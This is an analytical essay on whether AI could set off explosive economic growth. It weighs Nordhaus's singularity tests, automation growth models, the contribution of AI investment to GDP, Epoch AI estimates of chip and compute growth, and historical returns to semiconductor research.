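In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was about to take off. He argued that a takeoff depends mainly on whether information can replace other inputs, and he used a model in which it can. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, his model assumes a constant number of workers, capital technology that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and information capital (computers and software). Growth in this model accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant, because a growing share of output comes from capital, which can multiply.

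Such an economy would show symptoms long before growth exploded, and Nordhaus checked for them in US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital grows faster than output | It was falling slightly relative to output |
| Capital goods rapidly become cheaper | Prices fell slowly, except for computers |
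| Spending shifts towards goods that become cheaper | It tended to shift away from them |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent | It was rising, but would take about a century |
| Information makes up nearly all capital | Its share was rising, but would take over a century |

Five of the seven tests failed, and the other two pointed to a singularity at least about a century away. Nordhaus concluded that it was not near. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that even a singularity in 100 years would be one of the most important facts about the future.

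Jones and Tonetti's data allow a rough update. Capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. At that pace it would take about another 150 years to reach 100 percent, and larger profit margins could explain some of the rise. Computers' share of all income fell over the same period, so their share of capital's income also fell, from about 13 percent to 7 percent. This decline is evidence against a singularity, although Nordhaus measured the stock of information capital, not the income it earned.

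The tests are good evidence that ordinary computers were not causing an acceleration, but much weaker evidence about AI, because they assume that whatever will replace labour is already affecting the data. If AI becomes a good substitute for labour only when it can do nearly all of a job, past data would show little sign of it. Moravec's mixed case, in which growth looks almost normal less than a decade before it becomes infinite, is an extreme example of this problem.

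### What more computing did achieve

National statistics can hide large effects in particular fields. Thompson and colleagues collected records from two games and three practical uses of computers and estimated how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
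| Chess | 242 Elo points (a rating of playing strength) | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasting, 3 to 7 days ahead | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Some of these results are based on little data. The protein estimate uses five computer models. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. The 85 percent refers to what remained after they removed the trend towards harder drilling sites.

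The percentages in the last column also don't separate the effect of faster chips from that of better software. Programmers improved their algorithms during the same decades that computers became faster, so a statistical comparison can attribute the gains from both to computing power. The study itself mentions that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers have tested the effect of computing power directly, for example by giving a weather model twice the usual time to run. Such tests show that computing power helps, but they don't support every percentage in the table.

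In these fields, performance improved by a roughly constant amount each time computing power grew tenfold, so exponential growth in computing produced steady rather than accelerating progress. The average error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the US weather agency's computing power grew by about 48 percent a year. For added computing power to improve forecasts twice as fast, the tenfold increases would have to come twice as often.

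These results are compatible with weak links. In weather forecasting, computing was the scarce input, so more of it brought large improvements. But Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, less than 0.2 percent of GDP. For more computing to transform the whole economy, it would have to relieve a shortage of something nearly every industry needs, and the obvious candidate is labour.

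### Machines that replace workers

A spreadsheet makes an accountant more productive, but the company still needs the accountant. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to do the accountant's whole job would be different because investors could use it to expand the workforce, as they can already buy more machines. The larger economy could then pay for a still larger workforce.

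They work out how cheap such workers would have to be. In a simple model with no technological progress, the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. If an AI worker needs as much computing as one common estimate for the human brain, 10^15 operations per second, the hardware costs about $15,000. A saving rate of 20 percent is then enough, which is within the normal range for rich countries.

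In this formula, the required saving rate also depends heavily on chip quality. If each AI worker needed ten times as much computing, it would cost $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. If chips became ten times cheaper instead, people would need to save only 4 percent. The number of workers in such an economy would depend on how many chips the fabs could make. Cheap computing would remove the main bottleneck, the supply of labor, whereas ordinary computers only assisted human workers. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that AI can do all the work that people do.

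Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion and consider what happens if land and natural resources stay fixed. They assume these resources earn 5 percent of income, and machines earn the other 95 percent once AI can replace labour. In their model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy grows by about 1.5 percent a year when capital earns a third of income, and by 20 percent when it earns 95 percent. Fixed resources keep growth finite, but still allow it to be more than ten times as fast.

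Trammell and Korinek stress that capital and labour complement each other today, so their result describes a future that may or may not arrive soon. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think regulation could prevent it, but they find many other objections weak because critics rarely calculate how much a particular bottleneck would slow growth.

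### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can fully take over any task it does cheaply enough. The tasks still complement one another, so growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining ones. If machines never take over the last few percent, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

When capital's share of income is stable, the growth of output per worker in their model is roughly

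baseline growth + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Automation raises output because the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. Baseline growth, from people getting better at their work and from other causes, is about zero in their historical estimates. With σ at 0.3, x is multiplied by 1.43.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year (x) | Growth from automation | Time until half of the remaining tasks are gone |
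|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, the historical estimate | 2.4% a year | 41 years |
| 5% | 7% | 14 years |
| 10% | 14% | 7 years |
| 20% | 29% | 3.5 years |

This helps explain why fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks in the four-sector model of Davidson and colleagues. At any moment, the tasks that people still do limit output. But when machines take over half of those tasks, people can put more work into the other half, and the limit rises. If each round of automation comes sooner than the last, the limit rises at an accelerating rate. The earlier calculation about unlimited software is also correct, but it keeps the set of automated tasks fixed. The growth rates in the table require companies to build enough machines for each newly automated task, so slow construction of fabs or robots could still slow growth.

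Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures, one in which automation continues at its historical pace and one in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

The first simulation shows little change for decades. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites its result that output would be only 4 percent above trend by 2040. In the second, growth reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040, according to updated figures in Jones's May 2026 slides. Income in the second simulation's equations then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

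The two simulations differ because growth explodes when the strength of the feedback is above 1, and it is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second. By the model's approximate formula, the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent is just below the 1.75 percent at which growth would explode. Even in the first simulation, growth would eventually approach 19 percent a year. So in this model, weak links are a reason to expect a slow transition much more than a small one.

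In the second future, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", machines' productivity relative to people's grows by 9.5 percent a year, so it doubles about every seven years, compared with every two under Moore's law. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation would happen earlier than in any of Jones's scenarios. In the equation above, growth that fast requires machines to take over slightly more than a fifth of the remaining tasks every year, about twelve times the historical rate.

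Better AI would not settle the disagreement by itself. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. A rising automation rate across ordinary industries, including those where the work is physical, would be more informative evidence.

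### What AI spending has added to growth

When a company buys AI chips, the purchase can raise measured GDP at once, even if nobody uses the chips productively. When the chips help other companies produce more with the same workers, GDP rises again, usually later. Only the second effect is evidence that AI makes the economy more productive.

Spending on chips also raises the GDP of the country that makes them. If an American company buys a server made abroad, US investment rises by the price of the server, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract when calculating GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues find that US investment in information technology, minus technology imports, added to growth in 2025. AI accounts for only part of this investment.

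| Quarter of 2025 | US GDP growth, annual rate | Contribution of technology investment after imports |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.6% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Second | 3.8% | 0.6 |
| Third | 4.3% | 0.2 |

They put the contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, although the rounded figures in the table give closer to 15 percent. Other estimates were much higher because they did not subtract imports. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information equipment and software made up 92 percent of the increase in US demand in the first half of the year. Both figures can be right, since factories in other countries met much of that demand.

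Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so its contribution would fall to zero if spending levelled off, even at a very high amount. In an economy of about $30 trillion, spending on domestic production has to rise by about $300 billion in a year to add one percentage point to growth. Forecasters expected large technology companies to spend roughly that much on AI in all of 2025. For 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all announced higher investment, and Carpinelli and colleagues expected it to support growth at least as much as before.

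Data centres also add to GDP by selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building and cooling, and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. New data centres could therefore soon add about as much to GDP through sales as they did through construction. These sales, too, are different from a productivity gain among customers. A subscription a person buys counts directly towards GDP, but one a car maker buys is a business cost, and adds to GDP only if the company produces more or better cars or saves on other inputs.

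EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* concludes that nobody can yet be certain whether AI has affected the economy as a whole, or by how much. Forecasts for the coming decade differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. The larger estimate would be more than half of the 1.2 percent a year that US private business productivity has grown on average since 1950, but far short of explosive growth.

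## How fast computing capacity is growing, and whether growth is speeding up

So far, the chip industry's output is not growing by a larger percentage each year, though it should be if AI were already speeding up the industry. The AI computing capacity that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

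### From company accounts to computing capacity

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so these figures are estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using executives' remarks to investors, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price (*Methodology*). If Nvidia earned $37 billion from a chip that sells for $37,000, it sold about a million of them.

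The researchers then convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing each model's specified number of 8-bit operations per second. (These operations use numbers stored in eight binary digits, which makes arithmetic faster but less precise than using longer numbers.) Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The estimate for TPUs starts from Broadcom's revenue, while the estimate for Amazon's chips rests mainly on a company disclosure and the one for Huawei's on the work of outside analysts.

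Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is close, considering how many of its price figures come from press reports.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the true value for most chips could be about 1.5 times higher or lower than the estimate. The same percentage error in every quarter would not affect the growth rate. If the early 2024 estimate were exact but the true latest value were 1.5 times higher than estimated, growth would be 2.9-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If it were 1.5 times lower, growth would be 2.1-fold. The data are therefore good enough to rule out a return to the pace of 2023, but not to detect a small acceleration.

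### Fast growth at a steady rate

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. It described this as growth in total available capacity, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the trend was fitted to quarterly sales, like the newer one. The estimates differ mainly because the older trend started in 2022 and so included the surge of 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth gives an average of about 3.3. The two estimates are therefore consistent about past growth, and the newer one better reflects the current rate.

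At a steady 2.5-fold a year, output grows almost a hundredfold in five years. The doubling time stays at nine months, whereas it would shorten if growth were speeding up. The two patterns look alike on a chart with a linear scale, because each year's increase is larger than the last in both.

The total stock of chips is even less likely to show an acceleration soon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, that the stock tripled that year, and that 2.7 times as many H100-equivalents were added as in 2024. The earlier rows of the next table are derived from these figures. The last two rows assume that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and that no chips are retired.

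| Year | Sold during the year (million H100-equivalents) | Total sold so far | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9 times |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0 times |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7 times |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6 times |

The stock grew faster than sales in 2024 and 2025 because so few chips existed before the surge. As that effect fades, the stock's growth rate falls towards 2.5-fold. It would speed up only if sales grew much faster than they do now.

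None of this rules out a later acceleration, as Moravec's mixed case showed. Steady growth in output also doesn't prove that the feedback loops are weak, since most of the growth so far has a simpler explanation.

### Better chips or more money

Computing capacity sold equals the money spent on chips multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has improved by about 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, with a plausible range from 36 to 66 percent. If capacity sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 1.7 (2.5 divided by 1.49).

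However, the two rates use slightly different measures. The price estimate multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, which raises the score of Nvidia's GB300 because its 4-bit arithmetic is very fast. A GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s on that measure, but only about 2.5 H100s on the 8-bit measure behind the 2.5-fold figure. The difference matters because by the end of 2025 buyers were spending more on the GB300 than on all other AI chips combined.

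Recalculated from Epoch AI's quarterly table, computation per dollar improved by about 40 percent a year after adjusting for inflation, or 37 percent without that adjustment, if the GB300 is rated by its 8-bit operations. On that basis, better chips account for a factor of 1.37 in the 2.5-fold annual growth, and higher spending accounts for a factor of about 1.8, or nearly two thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

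Adding up the quarters in the same table shows that the mix has changed a great deal from year to year. Spending here is in constant dollars.

| Period | Measure | Growth in compute sold | From higher spending | From more computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | Operations times bits | 3.8 times | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 2024 to 2025 | Operations times bits | 3.1 times | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 8-bit operations | 2.7 times | 1.6 | 1.7 |

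In 2024 nearly all of the growth came from larger budgets, because most buyers were still getting the H100 or close variants of it. In 2025 Blackwell chips replaced them, and about half of the growth came from better chips. Chip quality improves in jumps, so one good year does not show that chip research has sped up. The 37 percent average covers both a flat period and a steep one, and it ends in 2025, while the 2.5-fold trend continues into 2026.

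Company accounts support the estimate for spending. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year, although that money also pays for buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this expenditure has roughly quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which works out at around 60 percent a year.

Spending can't grow this fast for long in an economy of ordinary size. Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and notes that this investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion. If it grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach 10 percent of world output in about four years. The hypothetical planner in GATE would be willing to spend that much, but real investors might stop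 much earlier. So even keeping computing capacity growing at today's rate would eventually require either much faster improvement in chips or much faster economic growth.

### Wafers that used to go into phones

Adding factory space takes time, even with more money. One way to make more AI chips in the meantime is to use wafers that would otherwise have become other chips, mostly phone and laptop processors.

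The best figures are for N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre manufacturing processes, which all the main AI chip designs are moving to in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These shares include processors and network chips for AI servers. Even if total N3 output stayed the same, AI would get about 1.4 times as many wafers in 2027 as in 2026.

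Raising AI's share of N3 production from 86 to 100 percent would multiply AI's supply by only 1.16 (1/0.86), and no phone chips would be made on N3.

Suppose that all AI chips came from N3 and that their combined computing capacity grew 2.5-fold in 2027. AI's larger share of N3 wafers would account for a factor of 1.43, and extra wafers and better chips would together account for the other 1.74. If extra wafers and better chips kept contributing 1.74 a year, growth would slow to about twofold in 2028, when AI took the last of the wafers, and to 1.74-fold in 2029, when its share could no longer rise. The doubling time would lengthen from nine months in 2027 to fifteen months in 2029.

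The actual decline should be more gradual. Phone makers are moving to TSMC's next process, N2, and AI chips will follow, so AI companies can outbid phone makers again. TSMC is also running its N3 lines beyond their nominal capacity and moving some steps to other fabs. But these sources of growth will also run out. If growth stayed at 2.5-fold without them, that would be much stronger evidence that the chip industry is accelerating than the same figure is today.

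Reallocating wafers to AI adds less computing capacity within a single year than one would expect from the share of wafers moved. Chiam and colleagues calculated that giving AI a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 1.5 million additional TPU v7 chips, or 3.5 million H100-equivalents. If AI chip sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the additional chips would provide roughly a tenth of the total computing capacity sold that year.

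Those chips would also need high-bandwidth memory, which is harder to get by diverting capacity from consumer devices because it takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25 percent fall in sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free ordinary memory production equal, in bits, to nearly 80 percent of 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory. Because of the larger area per bit, converting that capacity would raise the supply of high-bandwidth memory by only about a quarter.

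### The longer record

Chips were improving quickly long before AI companies began spending so heavily on them. The next table compares several generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, using Epoch AI's figures for price and performance and Nvidia's specifications for transistors.

| Measure | Chips compared | Total improvement | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | P100 (2016) to H100 (2022) | 3.9 times | 26% |
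| Transistors per dollar of the chip's price | P100 (2016) to GB300 (2025) | 2.5 times | 11% |
| 8-bit operations per watt | A100 (2020) to H100 (2022) | 1.8 times | 35% |
| Computation per dollar | P100 (2016) to GB300 (2025) | 37 times | 49% |

The rates differ because each measures a different part of the chip business. A GB300 has about 14 times as many transistors as a P100 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys only two and a half times as many transistors. This is based on the buyer's price, which includes memory and Nvidia's profit, and the cost of making a transistor may have changed at a different rate. The GB300 also does about 200 times as much computation, or roughly 15 times as much per transistor. Progress therefore looks slow when measured in transistors per dollar, even though computation per dollar rose 37-fold.

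The 49 percent a year in the last row matches the rate that Epoch AI finds for average purchases since 2023. The comparison is rough, because it uses one chip from each end of a nine-year period and counts the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic in full. Still, the recent rate is no higher than the long-run one, and it should be higher if AI tools had already made chip research much more productive. Chips designed with the AI tools of 2026 will not reach buyers for another year or more, so the match is weak evidence about the effect of those tools.

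The performance of the leading AI supercomputers also grew steadily, increasing 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip rose faster than performance per dollar because the chips also became more expensive. The record for the largest AI data centre has more recently doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than the world's chip output has grown, but one site can outgrow the total by taking a larger share of it.

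### Arithmetic and memory

For some uses, computing capacity is growing much faster than any of these rates. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it doubles every five and a half months. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations, the usual measure, grew only 2.6-fold, which means it takes nearly nine months to double.

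The gap arises because running an AI model depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read from memory the model's parameters and stored information about the text so far. If a chip can do the arithmetic for 1,000 tokens per second but can read its memory only fast enough for 200, it writes 200 tokens per second. Doubling its memory speed would raise that to 400, but faster arithmetic alone would not increase it.

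Serving many users together helps because the chips can read the parameters once for all of them. But each user's text needs its own space in memory, and an agent that has worked for hours accumulates a lot of text. Large models also need many chips, which must exchange results for every token. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduces an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

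H100-equivalents can be a very poor measure of a chip's capacity for such work. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's H200 as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China with reduced arithmetic speed, counts as only 0.15, yet it reads its memory slightly faster than an H100.

Training a model, by contrast, depends more on arithmetic, because it processes a great deal of text in parallel. The number of AI researchers or engineers that a company can run depends more on memory and links. If that number drives the feedback loops, the input to them grew in a year by nearly twice the standard figure. But without comparable figures for earlier years, one year of 4.6-fold growth is not evidence of acceleration. Memory and links may also have been catching up after a period in which arithmetic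 improved faster, in which case the two growth rates should move closer together.

Even this capacity does not seem to be keeping up with demand. *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that Emberson and Jaime Sevilla had found demand for tokens growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If this continues, Epoch AI expects prices for the most capable models to rise and everyday users to shift to smaller models. By May, the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had already risen about 30 percent that year.

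### How leading labs outgrow the world's supply

The companies developing the most advanced AI have been adding compute faster than the chip industry as a whole. OpenAI is the clearest case, because it has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, and computing capacity grew about fourfold each year because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the increase in computing capacity over the two years at about 17-fold.

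At the end of 2025, by the same estimates, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Most of these figures are quite uncertain, and DeepMind's could be from 1 to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6 million. The world had between 12 and 16 million in operation, depending on how long data centres take to install new chips, so the five used between 38 and 51 percent. Cloud customers, smaller AI developers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media used most of the rest.

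A lab whose compute grows faster than the world's takes a larger share of the total each year, and that share cannot exceed 100 percent. If labs' compute grows by a factor of *a* each year and the world's by a factor of *b*, the labs' share grows by a factor of *a/b* each year. The next table assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, close to their share at the end of 2025.

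| Yearly growth of the two labs | Yearly growth of the world's stock | Time until their share doubles | Time until they use 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |

The first row is Epoch AI's illustration from May 2026, when it expected the stock to keep tripling. The slower sales growth it reported in October brings the limit much closer, and expansion by other labs would bring it closer still. The two companies are trying to grow at such rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

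Once the labs have most of the computing capacity available to them, their growth will slow to the growth rate of the world's stock, even if chip companies expand as fast as ever. In the second row, it would drop from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year. The labs' growth is therefore poor evidence of whether chip production is speeding up or failing.

Compute for the largest training runs may already be growing more slowly for another reason, which is that labs have to divide their chips between training, experiments and paying customers. OpenAI used a larger share of its compute for customers in 2025 than in 2024, which left less of the increase for research. The highest estimate of training compute listed by Our World in Data is now 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The previous record listed by Epoch AI was about 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4 from July 2025.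 Training compute therefore less than doubled in fourteen months, far below the long-run trend of more than fourfold a year. However, about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest, so a larger run may be missing.

After reaching the limit, the labs could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole chip industry did too. With computation per dollar improving by 37 percent a year, spending would have to rise about 2.9-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2029 and reach about $25 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of what the world now produces. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically. If spending stopped growing after 2027, companies would still buy more compute in 2028 than in any earlier year. Based on the sales figures above, the world's stock of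 compute would grow by more than 80 percent that year.

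## Whether more research and more production make chips improve faster

Spending on AI chips can't keep growing by 80 percent a year for long, so the growth of computing capacity will increasingly depend on how fast the chips improve. Engineers might improve them faster by doing more research. Factories might also make chips more cheaply as they produce more of them, because workers and managers learn from practice. Economists have measured both effects for chips, and both look strong. But research budgets and production have grown together for half a century, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

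### Eighteen times as many researchers

The standard estimate of how much research it takes to keep Moore's law going comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They added up the research and development budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 manufacturers of chip-making equipment around the world from 1971 to 2014. For conglomerates that also did research on other products, they used patents to estimate how much of the budget went into semiconductors.

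They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of the money paid for equipment and materials. This "effective number of researchers" grew 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or by 6.8 percent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971.

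The returns to chip research, r_H, follow from the same two trends. In the four-sector model's equation for chip quality, the growth rate is δ·L^λ·H^(−β), where L is research and H is quality. It stays constant only if research grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of research equals β times the growth rate of quality. Since r_H = λ/β,

r_H = growth of chip quality / growth of research = 35% / 7% = 5.

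The 35 percent is a doubling every two years, expressed as a continuously compounded rate. (From one year to the next, it is a 41 percent increase.)

The exponent for duplicated effort, λ, cancels out of this calculation, but it affects how quickly chips would improve after a sudden increase in research. If AI raised research effort 18-fold within a year instead of over 43 years, progress would at first become 18 times as fast with λ = 1, and about nine times as fast with λ = 3/4, a value that Bloom and colleagues use as a check. They think duplication could be worse in a sudden expansion than in a gradual one, so history may be a poor guide to the first years of an AI research boom.

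### Harder to find, but still worth looking for

The 18-fold fall in research productivity is less discouraging than it sounds, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled between 21 and 22 times over the same years, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Each doubling therefore took about 15 percent more research than the one before. In most other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, the next doubling would take several times as much research as the last. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their estimates of β, with λ = 1.

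| What improves | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Returns to research | Research needed for the next doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of US public companies | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 11 times |
| Corn yields | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 | 23–150 times |

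(The exception is cotton. By one of two measures, its research productivity rose.)

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though a given amount of progress lowered it much less in chips. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to how quickly companies expanded chip research. Chips have so many uses that it was worth paying for ever more researchers, whose rapid progress used up the easier ideas sooner.

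The comparison between fields needs some caution, because a doubling doesn't mean the same thing in each. Corn yields will never grow a millionfold, so doubling them is a greater achievement than doubling the transistors on a chip. The chip-technology loop depends on how much more AI a dollar can run after the doubling.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), disputes that research productivity has fallen. They linked patents to all US companies with employees and found that the number of patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1 percent increase in a company's research spending went with 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more near the end. They conclude that research still produces ideas as well as it used to, and that other causes, such as regulation or weaker competition, may have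 held back growth.

This objection is stronger for the economy as a whole than for chips. Weak competition can reduce productivity growth without any shortage of ideas, but it is harder to see how it could distort a count of the transistors on a chip. The loop also doesn't depend on the number of ideas. If chip engineers now find twice as many ideas and each improves chips half as much, r_H is unchanged. Fort and colleagues' more relevant criticism is that the method can fit any history because it allows a different β for each field and period. Even a β that fits past data perfectly may not hold in the future.

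### How solid is the 5?

The result depends on whose research is included. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions. The last column shows the returns, which are 35 percent divided by each growth rate.

| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r_H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18 times | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Only the semiconductor share of every company's research | 8 times | 4.8% | 7.3 |
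| A broad measure, with conglomerates and newer memory firms at half weight | 26 times | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Semiconductor research at Intel alone | 347 times | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is the least useful. Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its budget grew enormously as it took over work that others had done. Without that figure, the range is about 4.6 to 7.3.

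All these measures omit university laboratories and companies that write chip-design software. This matters only if their research grew at a different rate from the research that was counted, since r_H depends on the growth of research, not its total. If the data miss more of the early research than of the later research, true growth was slower than measured and r_H is higher than 5. To keep this error small, Bloom and colleagues included many companies that have since disappeared.

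Ideas from other sciences are a bigger problem. Chip makers have benefited from advances in optics, chemistry and materials that they did not pay for. Bloom and colleagues point out that this makes research productivity look better than it is, so it cannot explain the decline they found. It also makes r_H look too high. Suppose that outside science contributed as much as chip research did, and that it grew by 4.3 percent a year, the rate they report for US research in general since the 1930s. Adding this to the 6.8 percent growth in chip research gives 11.1 percent, so the returns to chip research alone are 35/11.1, or about 3.2. AI that did research in every science would make up some of the difference between this and the higher estimate.

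An average over 43 years can also hide a decline in returns. If returns were 7 in the first half of the period and 4 in the second, research would have had to grow by 5 percent a year in the first half and by nearly 9 percent a year in the second to keep Moore's law going. Research growth would average about 7 percent a year, and the calculation would still give returns of 5, although the current value was 4.

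Finally, the number of transistors is only a proxy for what buyers want. If chip research has kept growing by 7 percent a year, the improvement in Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2016 implies returns of about 5.7 when measured by computation per dollar, but only 1.5 when measured by transistors per dollar at Nvidia's prices. The higher figure is closer to what the loop requires, but it includes gains that cannot continue. Part of the extra computation came from using shorter numbers, down to four binary digits, and designers can halve that length only twice more. Research budgets may also have grown by more than 7 percent a year during the AI boom, which would lower both figures.

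### From 5 to 4, by way of 6

In the Forethought paper that gives the odds for the three loops, Davidson and colleagues adjust the historical estimate before applying it to AI.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Returns to all the inputs of hardware research | 5 |
| AI adds thinking, which is 60 percent of those inputs, but no equipment | 3 |
| Better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI | 6 |
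| The easier ideas are used up | 4 |
| The current type of chip approaches its limits | lower, but "comfortably above 1" |

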